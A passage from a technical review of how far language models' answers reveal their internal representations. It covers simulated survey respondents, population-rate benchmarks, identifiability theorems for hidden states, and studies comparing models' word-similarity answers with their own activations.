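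GPT-6.1 Sol had the most extreme ratio, 4.6, on the one survey it answered. But it gave all 14 of a person's answers in a single response, so the earlier answers could have made the later ones more consistent with them. Newer models still exaggerate, but this result is not enough to conclude that stronger models exaggerate more.

A researcher could make the correlations weaker by making the answers more random. Let a question's reliability be the correlation between two answers that the same person gives to it on different occasions. If two questions are equally reliable, then

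$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{stable}} \times \text{reliability}$$

where $r_{\text{stable}}$ is the correlation between the stable opinions behind the answers. A stable correlation of 0.6 and a reliability of 0.5 give an observed correlation of 0.3. If the true figure among people is also 0.3, the simulation looks accurate, but only because two errors cancel.

Bang and colleagues found this in Qwen. Higher randomness, richer life stories and requests for more diverse opinions often brought the correlations close to human levels, but the simulated people's answers were then only 33% to 59% as reliable as those of humans. Real participants switched sides of the scale on 8% of questions after ten days, compared with 15% to 18% for the simulated ones. When Bang and colleagues made the answers consistent in most of these setups, correlations between unrelated topics rose to 1.6 to 1.9 times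 the human level.

The researchers got better results by giving each simulated person fixed, randomly chosen departures from their party's positions. This lowered Qwen's ratio to 1.10 at nearly human reliability, although the pattern of correlations still matched the human data less closely than a second sample of people would. The improvement is only weak evidence of what Qwen had learned, because the researchers supplied the missing variation themselves and also adjusted the answers to match published totals for each party.

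The models also matched the pattern of people's reactions to news stories but not their size. In a survey experiment about government spending, the simulated participants' reactions to different stories closely followed the human pattern (*r* = 0.85 for Qwen). But a story that shifted people's opinions on its own topic by 0.10 standard deviations shifted Qwen's by 0.64.

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) argues that simulated populations must reproduce correlations between answers, not just the totals for each question. According to Bang and colleagues, it found that neither describing people in the prompt nor further training reproduced the correlations in the World Values Survey. They also cite *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), in which a Gaussian copula, a statistical formula that involves no language model, matched the best simulated respondents.

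### How much depends on the settings

In Cummins's simulations, the correlation between two questionnaires ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. Cummins compared these results with a correlation of 0.26 from only 85 people, which is a weak test of accuracy. When Cummins repeatedly split the participants in half, the median difference between the two halves' correlations was 0.24. The simulations differed from the human figure by a median of 0.26, so on this measure they were hardly worse than a very small survey.

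Cummins gives firmer evidence from a repeat of a well-known simulation of American voters, using data from 500 participants in a 2016 election survey. A model received some of a person's answers and predicted a missing one, such as party, church attendance or voting. Cummins measured the association between each pair of variables with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (the strongest possible). Across 53 usable combinations of model, prompt and settings, the correlation between the simulated and real associations ranged from *r* = 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58.

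The combination that best reproduced the pattern of the real associations, GPT-3.5 with a high level of randomness, had a correlation of 0.84 with them, but its associations differed from the real ones by 0.09 on average. The original simulation, which used the older GPT-3, had a correlation of only 0.72 but an average difference of 0.05. Ranking these simulations by correlation alone would therefore put them in the wrong order for size.

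Researchers could choose the settings that work best on known data and then use them elsewhere. Cummins tried this by choosing settings on half of the participants and testing them on the other half. It worked quite well for the voters, with agreement falling from 0.88 to 0.80. It failed for the 85 participants, where the chosen settings gave a correlation of 0.17 in the first half, matching the true figure, but −0.02 in the other half, where the true figure was 0.36. Good settings also didn't carry over between topics. The version of GPT-3.5 that did best on the voters was in the bottom third on the two questionnaires.

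Kabus and colleagues could do something similar for the lung correlations. They could use a few pairs with good patient data to choose a wording, then test it on other pairs. A hundred patients would probably be too few for choosing the wording.

### Knowing averages and knowing associations

Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, tested whether models have learned how common things are in different groups. They built 169 tasks from ten US datasets on subjects including health, drug use, income and crime. In one task, the question is whether a person of a given age has ever used marijuana. The question includes one characteristic of the person in 75 tasks and two to five in the other 94.

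They obtained the model's estimate in two ways. In the first, they asked the model the question itself and rescaled the probabilities it gave to the possible answers to total 100%. For example, 0.01 for "yes" and 0.03 for "no" became 25% and 75%. In the second, they asked the model for the probability and had it choose a range, such as 0% to 5%.

The score for a task is

$$S = 100 \times \max\left(1 - \frac{D_{\text{model}}}{D_{\text{guess}}},\ 0\right)$$

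where $D_{\text{model}}$ is the distance between the model's probabilities and the real ones, averaged over groups according to their size. $D_{\text{guess}}$ is the same distance for an uninformed guess. That guess gives every answer the same probability or, in the tasks with several characteristics, always picks the more common answer, whichever is closer to the data. A score of 100 means that the estimates are statistically indistinguishable from the data.

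The best average scores from answer probabilities were 22 for tasks with one characteristic and 17 for tasks with several. When Plečko and colleagues asked for the probability directly, the best averages rose to 41 and 33.

Plečko and colleagues also compared the models with a rule that always gives the average rate for the whole population. This rule scored 46 on the 63 tasks used to test two closed models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. They write that using it as the zero point would push all the models' scores close to 0. The rule uses no characteristics, so a model could match its score without knowing any associations.

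To see why the rule does so well, suppose that 10% of people in one group have a disease, and 20% in another group of the same size.

| Estimates for the two groups | Average error | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% and 0% | 15 points | 0 |
| 15% and 15% | 5 points | 67 |
| 20% and 40% | 15 points | 0 |

Always giving the average scores 67 because the groups differ from the average by only 5 percentage points, while the uninformed guess of 0% is off by 15. Conversely, someone who gives 20% and 40%, as in the last row, correctly knows that the disease is twice as common in the second group but scores 0 because both rates are too high.

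The benchmark is therefore good evidence that the tested models estimated rates poorly. It is weaker evidence about associations, because a model can score low by getting the overall level wrong, the differences between groups wrong, or both. Plečko and colleagues conclude that the models lack knowledge of how real populations are distributed. Testing associations separately, however, would require correcting each model's overall level before scoring the differences between groups.

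The floor at 0 also hides any improvement in estimates that remain no better than an uninformed guess. When GPT-4.1 could search the web for each question, it still scored 0 on all 11 tasks it had failed without searching, though its estimates may have improved. The models in the benchmark are now old, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models would achieve.

### Where a mismatch can come from

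A gap between a model's answers and patient data has at least three parts:

$$r_{\text{answers}} - r_{\text{patients}} = (r_{\text{answers}} - r_{\text{network}}) + (r_{\text{network}} - r_{\text{text}}) + (r_{\text{text}} - r_{\text{patients}})$$

Here $r_{\text{network}}$ is the correlation the network has learned, under some chosen definition, and $r_{\text{text}}$ is the correlation reported in its training text. The prompt and the formula can distort the answers, the network can learn the text imperfectly, and the text can describe the patients inaccurately. The value of $r_{\text{patients}}$ also depends on which patients the question refers to. Comparing answers with patient data measures only the total error, so it can't show which of these sources produced a large gap, and a small gap may mean that errors have cancelled.

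Medical text can be misleading even when every paper is accurate. In their table of lung volumes, Chuang and Lin print the statistically significant correlations and replace the others with "NS" (non-significant). Someone who learned about lung function from many such tables would see numbers for the stronger correlations but not for many of the weak ones. This could make variables seem more closely related than they are, though nobody appears to have tested whether it affects language models.

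In *Seeds of Stereotypes*, Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024) searched RedPajama, an open collection of 1.2 trillion tokens, for mentions of 18 diseases and counted nearby words for race and gender. They compared the counts with real US figures and with patient cases GPT-4 had written for an earlier study. Terms for Black people made up 46% of the racial terms near diseases, although Black people are about 12% of the US population.

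GPT-4's cases often overrepresented a group more than the text did. This was true of Black patients with hypertension, lupus and several other diseases. Asian patients with hepatitis B were slightly overrepresented in the text and very heavily overrepresented in the cases. Hispanic patients with tuberculosis were an exception, since they were underrepresented in the text but overrepresented in the cases. Hansen and colleagues call their results mixed on whether frequency in the text determines the output.

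Word counts are a crude measure of a text's meaning. "Black" is also a color, writers often mention race only when a patient is not white, and a statement that a disease is rare in some group counts the same as a statement that it is common. Only 8% of disease mentions had a racial term nearby. RedPajama imitates the training data of a different model, because OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's. The study shows that associations in text, model output and real populations can all differ, but it can't show how much of GPT-4's exaggeration arose in training.

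*Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) made a similar three-way comparison between text collections such as the Pile, model outputs and the real prevalence of diseases in US demographic groups, and also found discrepancies. Later models from other countries can also be far from the local figures. Of the three Chinese models in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, Ernie overrepresented men the most. Men made up 79% of the hypertension patients in its cases, compared with 42% in national data.

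Choi and colleagues looked for a link between training text and their simulated survey answers. They found 187 passages in the training data of OLMo, an open model, that related false claims to features of the profiles. These passages often mentioned trust in science, social media use and health literacy, which were among the features the models relied on too heavily in their simulated answers. The models largely ignored participants' personal networks, which mattered among real people. Researchers may write less about networks, or combining facts about several acquaintances may be harder for a model than using a single trait. Choi and colleagues present the link as exploratory.

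Models' answers can also show associations that could not have come from training text. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which people and models read about the behavior of two abstract groups, one mentioned more often than the other. People tend to link common behaviors with the more often mentioned group, even without good evidence. The models did so more strongly, choosing the less often mentioned group 31 percentage points less often than people in one test and 9 points less often in another. If something similar happens when a model compares invented patients, its answers could exaggerate a correlation it had learned correctly.

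For the lung correlations, the easiest explanation to test would be the choice of population. Kabus and colleagues already describe patient groups in some of their prompts, so they could describe men with COPD who, like those in Taiwan, have a mean age of 68 and a mean FEV1 of 54% of the predicted value. If the correlation between DLCO and TLC turned negative, the original prompt's vagueness would explain much of the mismatch. If it stayed near 0.75, the error would come from the training text, the network or the method. Researchers would then need to look inside the network to find out which, and they could not check the training text directly because OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b but not its training data.

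## What outputs can reveal about internals in principle

Two networks can give identical answers to every question and still arrange their internal representations differently. How much the representations can differ depends on the layer and on whether we see the networks' output probabilities or only their chosen answers.

### Identical outputs, different angles

Suppose a small network turns one input into the hidden state (1, 0) and another into (0, 1). The two states are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. The next layer multiplies a state's first number by 3 and its second by 5, then adds the results, giving outputs of 3 and 5.

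Now multiply every hidden state by the matrix $A$, and the next layer's weights by its inverse:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first hidden state is still (1, 0), but the second becomes (1, 1), and the cosine between them rises to $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71. The next layer's weights change from (3, 5) to (3, 2). The outputs are still 3 and 3 + 2 = 5, and the output for every other input is also unchanged, because the inverse cancels the matrix.

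If the top right entry of $A$ is $k$ instead of 1, the cosine is $k/\sqrt{k^2+1}$, which can be anything between −1 and 1. The outputs therefore can't show whether the network represents the two inputs as similar, unrelated or nearly opposite.

### Which internal associations survive

The same matrix affects the three definitions of an internal association differently. The earlier toy network, for example, has separate slots for FEV1 and DLCO. The two numbers correlate at 0.4, and raising FEV1 by 1 raises the DLCO estimate by 0.5.

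After multiplication by $A$, the first slot holds FEV1 plus DLCO and the second holds DLCO. A probe for FEV1 must now subtract the second slot from the first, so its weights are (1, −1), while the weights for DLCO are still (0, 1). An experimenter adds (1, 0) to raise FEV1 by 1 and (1, 1) to raise DLCO by 1.

| Measure of association | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the steering directions | 0 | 0.71 |
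| Cosine between the probes' weights | 0 | −0.71 |
| Correlation between the probes' readings | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Change in the DLCO estimate when FEV1 rises by 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The correlation and the steering effect survive, but the angle doesn't, and its new sign depends on which vectors one compares. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, explain why. When the hidden states are multiplied by $A$, a steering direction $v$ and a probe's weights $w$ change in different ways:

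$$v' = Av, \qquad w' = (A^{-1})^\top w$$

The two kinds of direction are easy to confuse because both are lists of numbers of the same length. In the changed network, steering along the FEV1 probe's weights would raise FEV1 by 2 and lower DLCO by 1, leaving the DLCO estimate unchanged. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the two kinds of direction for a single feature can be almost perpendicular if their lengths are not restricted.

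Probe readings and steering effects stay the same under a change of coordinates only if certain conditions hold. Researchers often fit probes with a penalty on large weights, because a hidden state can contain more numbers than there are training examples. Yao and colleagues point out that the usual penalty makes the fitted probe depend on the coordinates, so its readings may change. For steering, the push has to be transformed along with the hidden states. Rescaling every steering direction to length 1 would make the strength of the push differ between networks. Removing a direction from the hidden states, another common intervention, also depends on the coordinates because it relies on right angles. Cosines stay the same only under rotations, reflections and uniform scaling.

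These changes of coordinates also exist in real language models. Attention sets how much each token draws on the others by comparing two lists of numbers, called a query and a key. In the basic version of attention, one can multiply all queries by an invertible matrix and adjust the keys to compensate without changing any output, so the cosine between two queries depends on an arbitrary choice of weights. The main hidden states are less flexible, because most language models rescale them by their length between layers, and $A$ changes some lengths more than others. But this only limits how one can rewrite a given network, and a separately trained network with the same outputs could still have different angles.

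### The same function with almost any similarity table

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) derives the full range of possible solutions for a network with two layers of weights and nothing non-linear between them. It assumes a standard measure of error, such as squared error, and a hidden layer at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output. The results hold for any training data and any training method.

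Networks that solve a task equally well can have nearly any table of similarities between their hidden states. Researchers showed this by choosing weights that arranged the hidden states of a set of items in the shape of an elephant, although the task was to place the items in a hierarchy.

The table is unique only under further restrictions, such as requiring the weights to be as small as possible overall, or requiring the hidden states and the second layer's weights to be jointly as small as possible. These two restrictions generally lead to different tables, so two networks that compute the same function can differ in which inputs they represent as similar, even if each satisfies one of the restrictions.

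For non-linear networks, Braun and colleagues rely on demonstrations. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognize handwritten digits, then adjusted it until its activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted digit stayed the same for every training image, but the probabilities could change, so this shows how much the activations can vary when one sees only the chosen answers. They could also disrupt the similarity table without changing the outputs at all, for instance by adding units whose activity has no effect on the next layer.

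Conversely, networks with identical hidden states can compute different functions if their later layers differ, much as the three decision rules give different answers from the same stored correlation. The agreement that Schiekiera and colleagues measured between answers and hidden states is therefore an empirical finding about particular networks and is not mathematically guaranteed.

### What identical probabilities determine

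Output probabilities reveal much more about a language model's last hidden state, from which it calculates the next token. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proved that if two models give the same probabilities for every input, their last hidden states are the same up to an invertible linear map.

The proof is short. A language model has a fixed vector $g_a$ for each token $a$, and the token's probability after the text $x$ is proportional to $\exp(g_a \cdot f(x))$, where $f(x)$ is the last hidden state. For any two tokens, the proportionality factor cancels, leaving

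$$\log\frac{p(a \mid x)}{p(b \mid x)} = (g_a - g_b)\cdot f(x)$$

Each log ratio therefore measures the hidden state along one direction. If two models have identical probabilities, their log ratios are equal. With as many independent token pairs as the hidden state has dimensions, one can solve the resulting equations to write one model's hidden state as a matrix times the other's.

The theorem requires the two models' hidden states to be the same length and their token vectors to be varied enough. That variety requires at least one more token than there are numbers in the hidden state. Language models easily meet this minimum. For example, the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has about 50,000 tokens and hidden states of 768 numbers.

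Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, apply this to probes. A linear probe for one model has a counterpart in the other that gives the same score on every input. So at the last layer, the output probabilities determine the correlation between two given probes' readings over a set of prompts, but not the cosine between the probes' weights. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, drop the requirement that the token vectors be varied. They show that, under suitable conditions, many linear properties hold either in every model with the same output probabilities or in none. For example, if the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" in one such model, it is parallel in all of them, because linear maps keep parallel lines parallel even when they change angles.

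None of this reveals much about earlier layers, where a model may do most of the computation that relates FEV1 to DLCO. At these layers, even the correlation between probe readings can change without affecting the outputs, as in the earlier example of a network that stores cubes. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) extends approximate guarantees to earlier layers, but these hold only if the later layers neither greatly magnify nor nearly erase differences between hidden states. Researchers would have to check this condition for the model they are studying.

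### Probabilities and chosen answers

In the triplet study, Kabus and colleagues recorded only whether the model answered "1" or "2". If a model gives "2" a probability of 0.6 for one set of patients and 0.95 for another, and always gives the more likely answer, the recorded answer is "2" in both cases. The log ratios of the probability of "2" to that of "1" are 0.41 and 2.94, so the second hidden state lies about seven times as far along the direction that separates the two answers.

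Sampling answers repeatedly recovers part of this information, but slowly. If the true probability of "2" is 0.6, its share among three answers has a standard error of 0.28, and reducing this to 0.05 takes about 100 answers. The exact probability of a rare token provides another measurement of the hidden state, but a token with a probability of one in a million would appear only about once in a million answers.

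A hidden state in gpt-oss-120b contains 2,880 numbers, and even exact probabilities for "1" and "2" would give only one measurement of it per question. The probabilities of the other tokens would provide more measurements. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) discusses how output probabilities can expose properties of a model's last layer but leave much about the earlier layers undetermined.

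### Nearly equal probabilities

Two separately trained models almost never produce exactly equal probabilities. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that models with nearly equal probabilities need not have nearly equivalent hidden states.

They measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the log ratio of two models' probabilities, weighted by the first model's probabilities. It is 0 when the models agree completely, and ordinary language model training essentially reduces it. However small a limit is set on the divergence, some pairs of models stay within it even though their last hidden states are far from linearly related.

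In this construction, each model's hidden states form clusters, one for each output, and the second model has the clusters in a different order. Lengthening the output vectors makes both models more confident in the same answers. As the length rose from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. On a scale from 0 to 1, a measure of how well a linear map relates the two models' hidden states never exceeded 0.001.

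This can happen because unlikely outputs add almost nothing to the divergence. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and the other gives it one in a trillion, the token adds only about 0.000014. But its log probabilities differ by 13.8, which can correspond to a large difference between the hidden states.

In a follow-up, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, show that a different measure does provide a guarantee. It compares the models' logits, the scores from which they calculate probabilities, and gives unlikely tokens as much weight as likely ones. If every probability is at least $\tau$, the two measures are related by

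$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 \le \frac{4(\log \tau)^2}{\tau}\, d_{\text{KL}}$$

With 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ can be at most 1/50,000, so the factor in front of the divergence is at least 23 million. A divergence of 0.0001 would then guarantee only that the squared logit distance is below about 2,300, which is too weak to be useful.

The triplet answers are even further from meeting the theorem's conditions. They cover two tokens, a narrow set of questions and a few samples per question. A close match between a surrogate and these answers therefore doesn't mathematically guarantee anything about any of the three internal associations.

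### Whether training narrows the possibilities

These results describe which networks could exist, but training may produce only a small share of them. If training reliably favors certain internal arrangements, networks that give similar answers could usually have similar internals, even though similar answers don't guarantee it.

Braun and colleagues identify a possible reason. In their linear networks, robustness to small random changes in the weights favors solutions whose similarity tables follow from the task. Robustness to input noise and accuracy on new data do not favor such solutions. Before they altered their digit network, which they had trained from small initial weights, it also had a similarity table that reflected the task. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) reports that, on another task, training consistently led to a sparse solution,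 although other internal arrangements would have produced the same probabilities.

Roeder and colleagues found that the last hidden states of separately trained image models became more linearly similar with more data and larger networks. Across the four sizes of GPT-2, the last layers were much more similar than the earlier layers they examined. These results fit the theorem, but they suggest that outputs may reveal less about earlier layers.

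Lee and Kondor moved probes from Qwen-2.5-7B to Mistral-7B, a model from a different company, by aligning the two models' hidden states on the same unlabeled texts. They measured each probe by the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. For sentiment, this was 0.975 in Qwen and 0.972 in Mistral. For attempts to bypass a model's safety rules, it fell from 0.974 to 0.669, so the two models share only some of their structure.

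Two training runs can also produce quite different internals. Nielsen and colleagues trained an image classifier twice, and the truck cluster lay between the automobile and ship clusters in one version and between the automobile and horse clusters in the other. The test losses were almost the same, 1.19 and 1.18, but the KL divergence between the models was about 1.1, so they performed about equally well without assigning nearly equal probabilities. The hidden states also had only two dimensions, and in a separate experiment wider networks learned more similar representations.

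The strongest counterexample is in the 2026 follow-up, where Nielsen and colleagues trained "student" models to imitate a "teacher" that recognized birds. Students trained with the KL divergence identified the type of bird slightly more accurately than the teacher, at 93% against 91%. But a linear probe on their hidden states identified attributes such as crest color only 6% of the time, compared with 92% for the teacher and 3% by chance. For students trained to match the teacher's logits, the probe's accuracy was 72% to 75%. These students also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence, so some of the difference may reflect how well each training method worked. The models were small, with ten numbers in each hidden state, and nobody has repeated the experiment with large language models.

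Even if training always led to the same internals, researchers would need to learn how those internals relate to the answers. They could learn this from open models, where they can record both, and then test whether the relation holds in models they had set aside. They would have a reason to apply it to a closed model only if it passed that test.

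## Comparisons of a model's answers with its own hidden states

With an open model, researchers can record both its answers and its hidden states and check how well they match. Schiekiera and colleagues did this for word similarity in work they presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference. They knew of no earlier study that had directly compared a model's answers with its own hidden states over the same set of words. They collected more than 17.5 million responses about 5,000 common English nouns from eight open chat models, each with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

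### Forced choice and free association

In the forced-choice task, the model is given a cue noun and a list of 16 other nouns, and must choose the two that are "most similar or closely related" to the cue. The prompt includes an example in which the cue is "dog" and the right output is "cat, leash". For each cue, the researchers shuffled the other 4,999 nouns and divided them into 313 lists, so each of them appeared once as a candidate for that cue. This took about 1.57 million questions per model.

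In the free-association task, the model receives only the cue and writes five single-word associations. The researchers repeated this 126 times per cue, with some randomness, to collect about as many associations as in the forced-choice task.

They measured the similarity of two cues by comparing all the words the model chose for each. "Dog" and "cat" count as similar if the model chose many of the same words for both, whether or not it chose "cat" for "dog". In forced choice, each cue has up to 626 chosen words, two from each list. If two cues with 626 words each share 200 of them, their cosine similarity is 200/626, or 0.32. If the model chose at random, they would share about 78 words and have a similarity of 0.13.

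Some words are popular choices for almost any cue and reveal little about it, so the researchers gave them less weight. In forced choice, the weight of a word is about $\log(5000/c)$, where $c$ is the number of cues for which the model chose it. A word chosen for 2,500 cues gets a weight of 0.7, and a word chosen for 50 gets 4.6.

Free association produces a much emptier table. On average, a model gave only about 22 different words per cue, out of more than 18,000 across all cues. Many pairs of cues therefore have no responses in common and get a similarity of 0. The table can't show which of these pairs are more distantly related than others.

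### Comparing two tables of similarities

The researchers made a second table for the same words from the model's hidden states. They recorded the hidden state at the cue word in each layer and subtracted the average over all the words, because hidden states share a large component that would otherwise make the words in most pairs look alike. They then calculated the cosine between the hidden states for each pair of words.

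Representational similarity analysis correlates the two tables. One can picture a scatter plot with a point for each pair of words, where the horizontal position is the pair's similarity in the answers and the vertical position is its similarity in the hidden states. The result for layer $\ell$ is the ordinary Pearson correlation over these points:

$$r_\ell = \mathrm{corr}\left(S^{\text{answers}}_{ij},\ S^{\text{hidden}}_{ij,\ell}\right) \quad \text{over pairs } i<j$$

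The 5,000 nouns form about 12.5 million pairs, of which the researchers sampled 500,000. The method doesn't require matching individual numbers in the hidden state with individual answers, which would be impossible because the two share only the words.

But a Pearson correlation ignores scale. If every similarity in the answers were half its value in the hidden states, $r_\ell$ would still be 1. This seriously limits its use for checking a figure such as the 0.72 between FEV1 and DLCO. Even if $r_\ell$ were 1, the network's value could be 0.36 rather than 0.72, as long as its other associations differed from the answers by the same factor.

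### A loose match

Averaged over all layers, prompts and models, the forced-choice table correlated with the hidden-state table at 0.43. The researchers also tested three tables that did not come from the model's answers. One came from FastText, an older method that gives each word a fixed list of numbers, and another from BERT, an early language model from Google. The third, which they call the cross-model consensus, was the average of the other seven models' hidden-state tables.

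| Source of the table | Correlation with the model's hidden states | Variance in common | Overlap of 5 nearest words | Overlap of 200 nearest words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus of the other models | 0.74 | 55% | 51% | 56% |
| Forced choice | 0.43 | 18% | 20% | 29% |
| FastText | 0.20 | 4% | 15% | 21% |
| Free association | 0.18 | 3% | 18% | below 18% |
| BERT | 0.11 | 1% | 16% | 19% |

With half a million pairs, a correlation of 0.43 is far too large to be a coincidence, but it leaves about 82% of the variance in hidden-state similarity unexplained. Knowing how similar two words are in the answers reduces the typical error in guessing their hidden-state similarity by only about 10%, because $\sqrt{1-0.43^2}$ is 0.90.

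The overlap columns compare each word's closest neighbors. On average, only one of the five nouns nearest to a noun such as "dog" in the hidden states is also among the five nearest in forced choice, but this is about 200 times the overlap expected by chance. Among the 200 nearest nouns, the overlap is 29%, about seven times chance.

Free association did almost as well as forced choice for the five nearest words, despite its much lower correlation. The empty table probably explains this. Open-ended answers can identify a word's closest relatives but give little information about distant words, and nearly all pairs are distant. Schiekiera and colleagues conclude that tasks which force a comparison within a fixed set reveal more of a model's internal structure than other behavioral tasks do. This is encouraging for the questions used by Kabus and colleagues, which also force a choice, although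 they compare patients rather than words.

### Other models as better predictors

The consensus of the other models matched a model's hidden states much better than the model's own answers did. Schiekiera and colleagues describe forced choice as recovering 58% of the consensus's alignment, the ratio of 0.43 to 0.74. Squaring both values to compare variance explained gives a ratio of about a third.

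The comparison favors the consensus in some ways. The consensus averages about 250 layers of detailed numbers, recorded with the same prompts as the hidden states being matched, while a forced-choice answer records only two picks out of 16. Still, the result suggests another possible explanation for the 0.43. All eight models learned from similar text that dogs are more like cats than like ceilings, so a model's answers could match its hidden states simply because both reflect what every model has learned. In that case, one could learn little about this particular model from its answers.

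The researchers tested for this with a regression that predicted the hidden-state similarity of word pairs. They fitted it on 80% of the words and tested it on pairs formed from the other 20%. Using FastText, BERT and the consensus, the regression explained 56.9% of the variance on average (R² = 0.569). Adding both kinds of answers raised this to 58.7%. So the answers accounted for about 4% of what the other predictors had left unexplained. (The paper gives an average gain of 0.022 for forced choice alone, slightly more than the 0.018 for both tasks together. This can happen with new words, because an unhelpful predictor can make a regression less accurate.)

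The gain from forced choice varied a lot. For Gemma 2 9B, it was 0.159 when the hidden states came from ordinary sentences. The mean gain fell from 0.022 to 0.004 when the researchers did not subtract the average hidden state.

Averaging the hidden states of open models might therefore give a better map of word meanings inside a closed model than the closed model's own answers do. This assumes that the closed model resembles the open ones, which nobody outside the company that made it can check. The average also can't reveal anything peculiar to one model, and an auditor looking for a bias may care mostly about such peculiarities.

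Each model's answers are distinctive. A classifier given a word's forced-choice similarities to 1,000 other words identified which of the eight models had produced them 99.96% of the time, compared with 58.7% for free association and 12.5% by chance. But differences in answers need not come from differences in stored meanings. A tendency to choose words near the start of a list, for example, could also help identify a model.

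The consensus also shows why a correlation between two tables is not evidence that one produced the other. Tables from different models match closely, even though Llama's hidden states cannot influence Gemma. Likewise, a model's answers could match the hidden states in some layer without depending on them. Schiekiera and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is correlational and suggest changing or removing particular activations to see whether the answers shift as expected.

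### The choice of layer and prompt

A word's hidden state varies with its context, so the researchers measured it in four ways: as an average over 50 sentences from the web, in the question "What is the meaning of the word…?", and in the instructions for each of the two tasks.

The average correlation between forced choice and the hidden states was 0.35 with the web sentences, 0.43 with the question about meaning, and 0.46 with either set of task instructions. The best match was about 30% of the way through the network for the three short prompts and about 72% for the web sentences. The researchers suggest that ordinary sentences mix different senses and topics, which dilutes the meaning of the word itself.

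The extremes are much further apart. For Gemma 2 9B with the forced-choice instructions, the correlation averaged 0.55 over layers, or about 30% of the variance. For Qwen2.5 7B with the web sentences, it averaged 0.08, or less than 1%. Someone who tested only one combination could have reached a very different conclusion about whether answers reflect internal representations, depending on which one they chose.

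None of the four methods recorded the hidden states while the model was choosing. Even the version with the forced-choice instructions left out the list of candidates. The experiment therefore compares the answers with a general representation of each word, and a model may represent "dog" differently when comparing it with "leash" and "kiwi".

The match was also weaker for less common words. The correlation was 0.47 for the most frequent third of the nouns, 0.44 for the middle third and 0.37 for the least frequent third. All 5,000 are common nouns, and terms like "DLCO" are much rarer, so the match for medical variables could be even weaker.

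### Word triplets in 32 models

The workshop paper *Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) tested chat models on 2,539 word triplets. The question for each triplet was which of two words is closer in meaning to a third, and the right answer was the majority choice among at least 17 people. The researchers took two answers from each model for every triplet. One was the model's reply, and the other was the word whose hidden state had the higher cosine similarity to the third word's.

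The 32 models included some that only continue text, for which the researchers used only the hidden states. The chat models below show the main pattern:

| Model | Hidden states agree with people | Replies agree with people |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 80% | 44% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 78% | 57% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 79% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79% | 79% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 80% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81% | 69% |
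| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 82% |

The smallest models' hidden states matched people's judgments about as often as the larger models' did, and nearly as often as a typical person agreed with the majority (82%). But the small models' answers were close to chance. The hidden-state figures are somewhat inflated because they come from whichever layer did best on the same triplets, but that is hard to accept as the explanation for a gap of more than 30 percentage points between hidden states and answers.

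Linhardt and colleagues compared both kinds of answers with people's choices, but not directly with each other. For Llama 3.2 1B, the hidden states matched people's choices on 80% of the triplets and the replies did on 48%, so the two must differ on at least 32%. For Qwen 2.5 7B, both figures were 79%, so the two could agree on every triplet, or on as few as 58% if their errors fell on different triplets. If their errors were independent, they would agree on about 67%.

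The small models' results also show that associations can be weak in a model's answers without being weak in its hidden states. This bears on Kabus and colleagues' suggestion that gpt-oss-20b's slightly weaker correlations mean it internalized them less strongly, although the task was different and the models that struggled were far smaller than gpt-oss-20b.

The hidden states reproduced which word people preferred better than how clear the preference was. The amount of agreement among people correlated only weakly, below 0.4 in all models, with how much closer one candidate was to the third word than the other in the hidden states. Linhardt and colleagues suggest a pattern in some of the errors, based on a small number of examples. They think people sometimes match words by association, while models more often match them by type. For example, most people thought "meow" was closer in meaning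 to "cat" than "rat" was, but "rat" was closer in the hidden states of every text-continuation model.

### Stereotypes in answers and in embeddings

Research on bias has a longer history of comparing what models write with their embeddings, a general term for lists of numbers that represent words or texts. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, gave models a list of words and asked them to write one of two labels next to each. In one case, GPT-4 had to label school subjects "girl" or "boy". It gave each label to seven subjects. Five of the seven "girl" subjects were in the humanities and arts, and five of the seven "boy" subjects were in science and mathematics. The bias score adds the two shares and subtracts 1:

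$$\frac{5}{7} + \frac{5}{7} - 1 = 0.43$$

A score of 0 means no stereotype and 1 means a perfect one.

Across prompts, GPT-4's scores correlated at 0.36 with scores from embeddings, so an embedding reveals little about how the model will respond to a particular prompt. The correlation rose to 0.72 when Bai and colleagues averaged the scores over the prompts for each stereotype, which removes the effect of individual wordings. The two methods therefore broadly agree on which stereotypes are strong.

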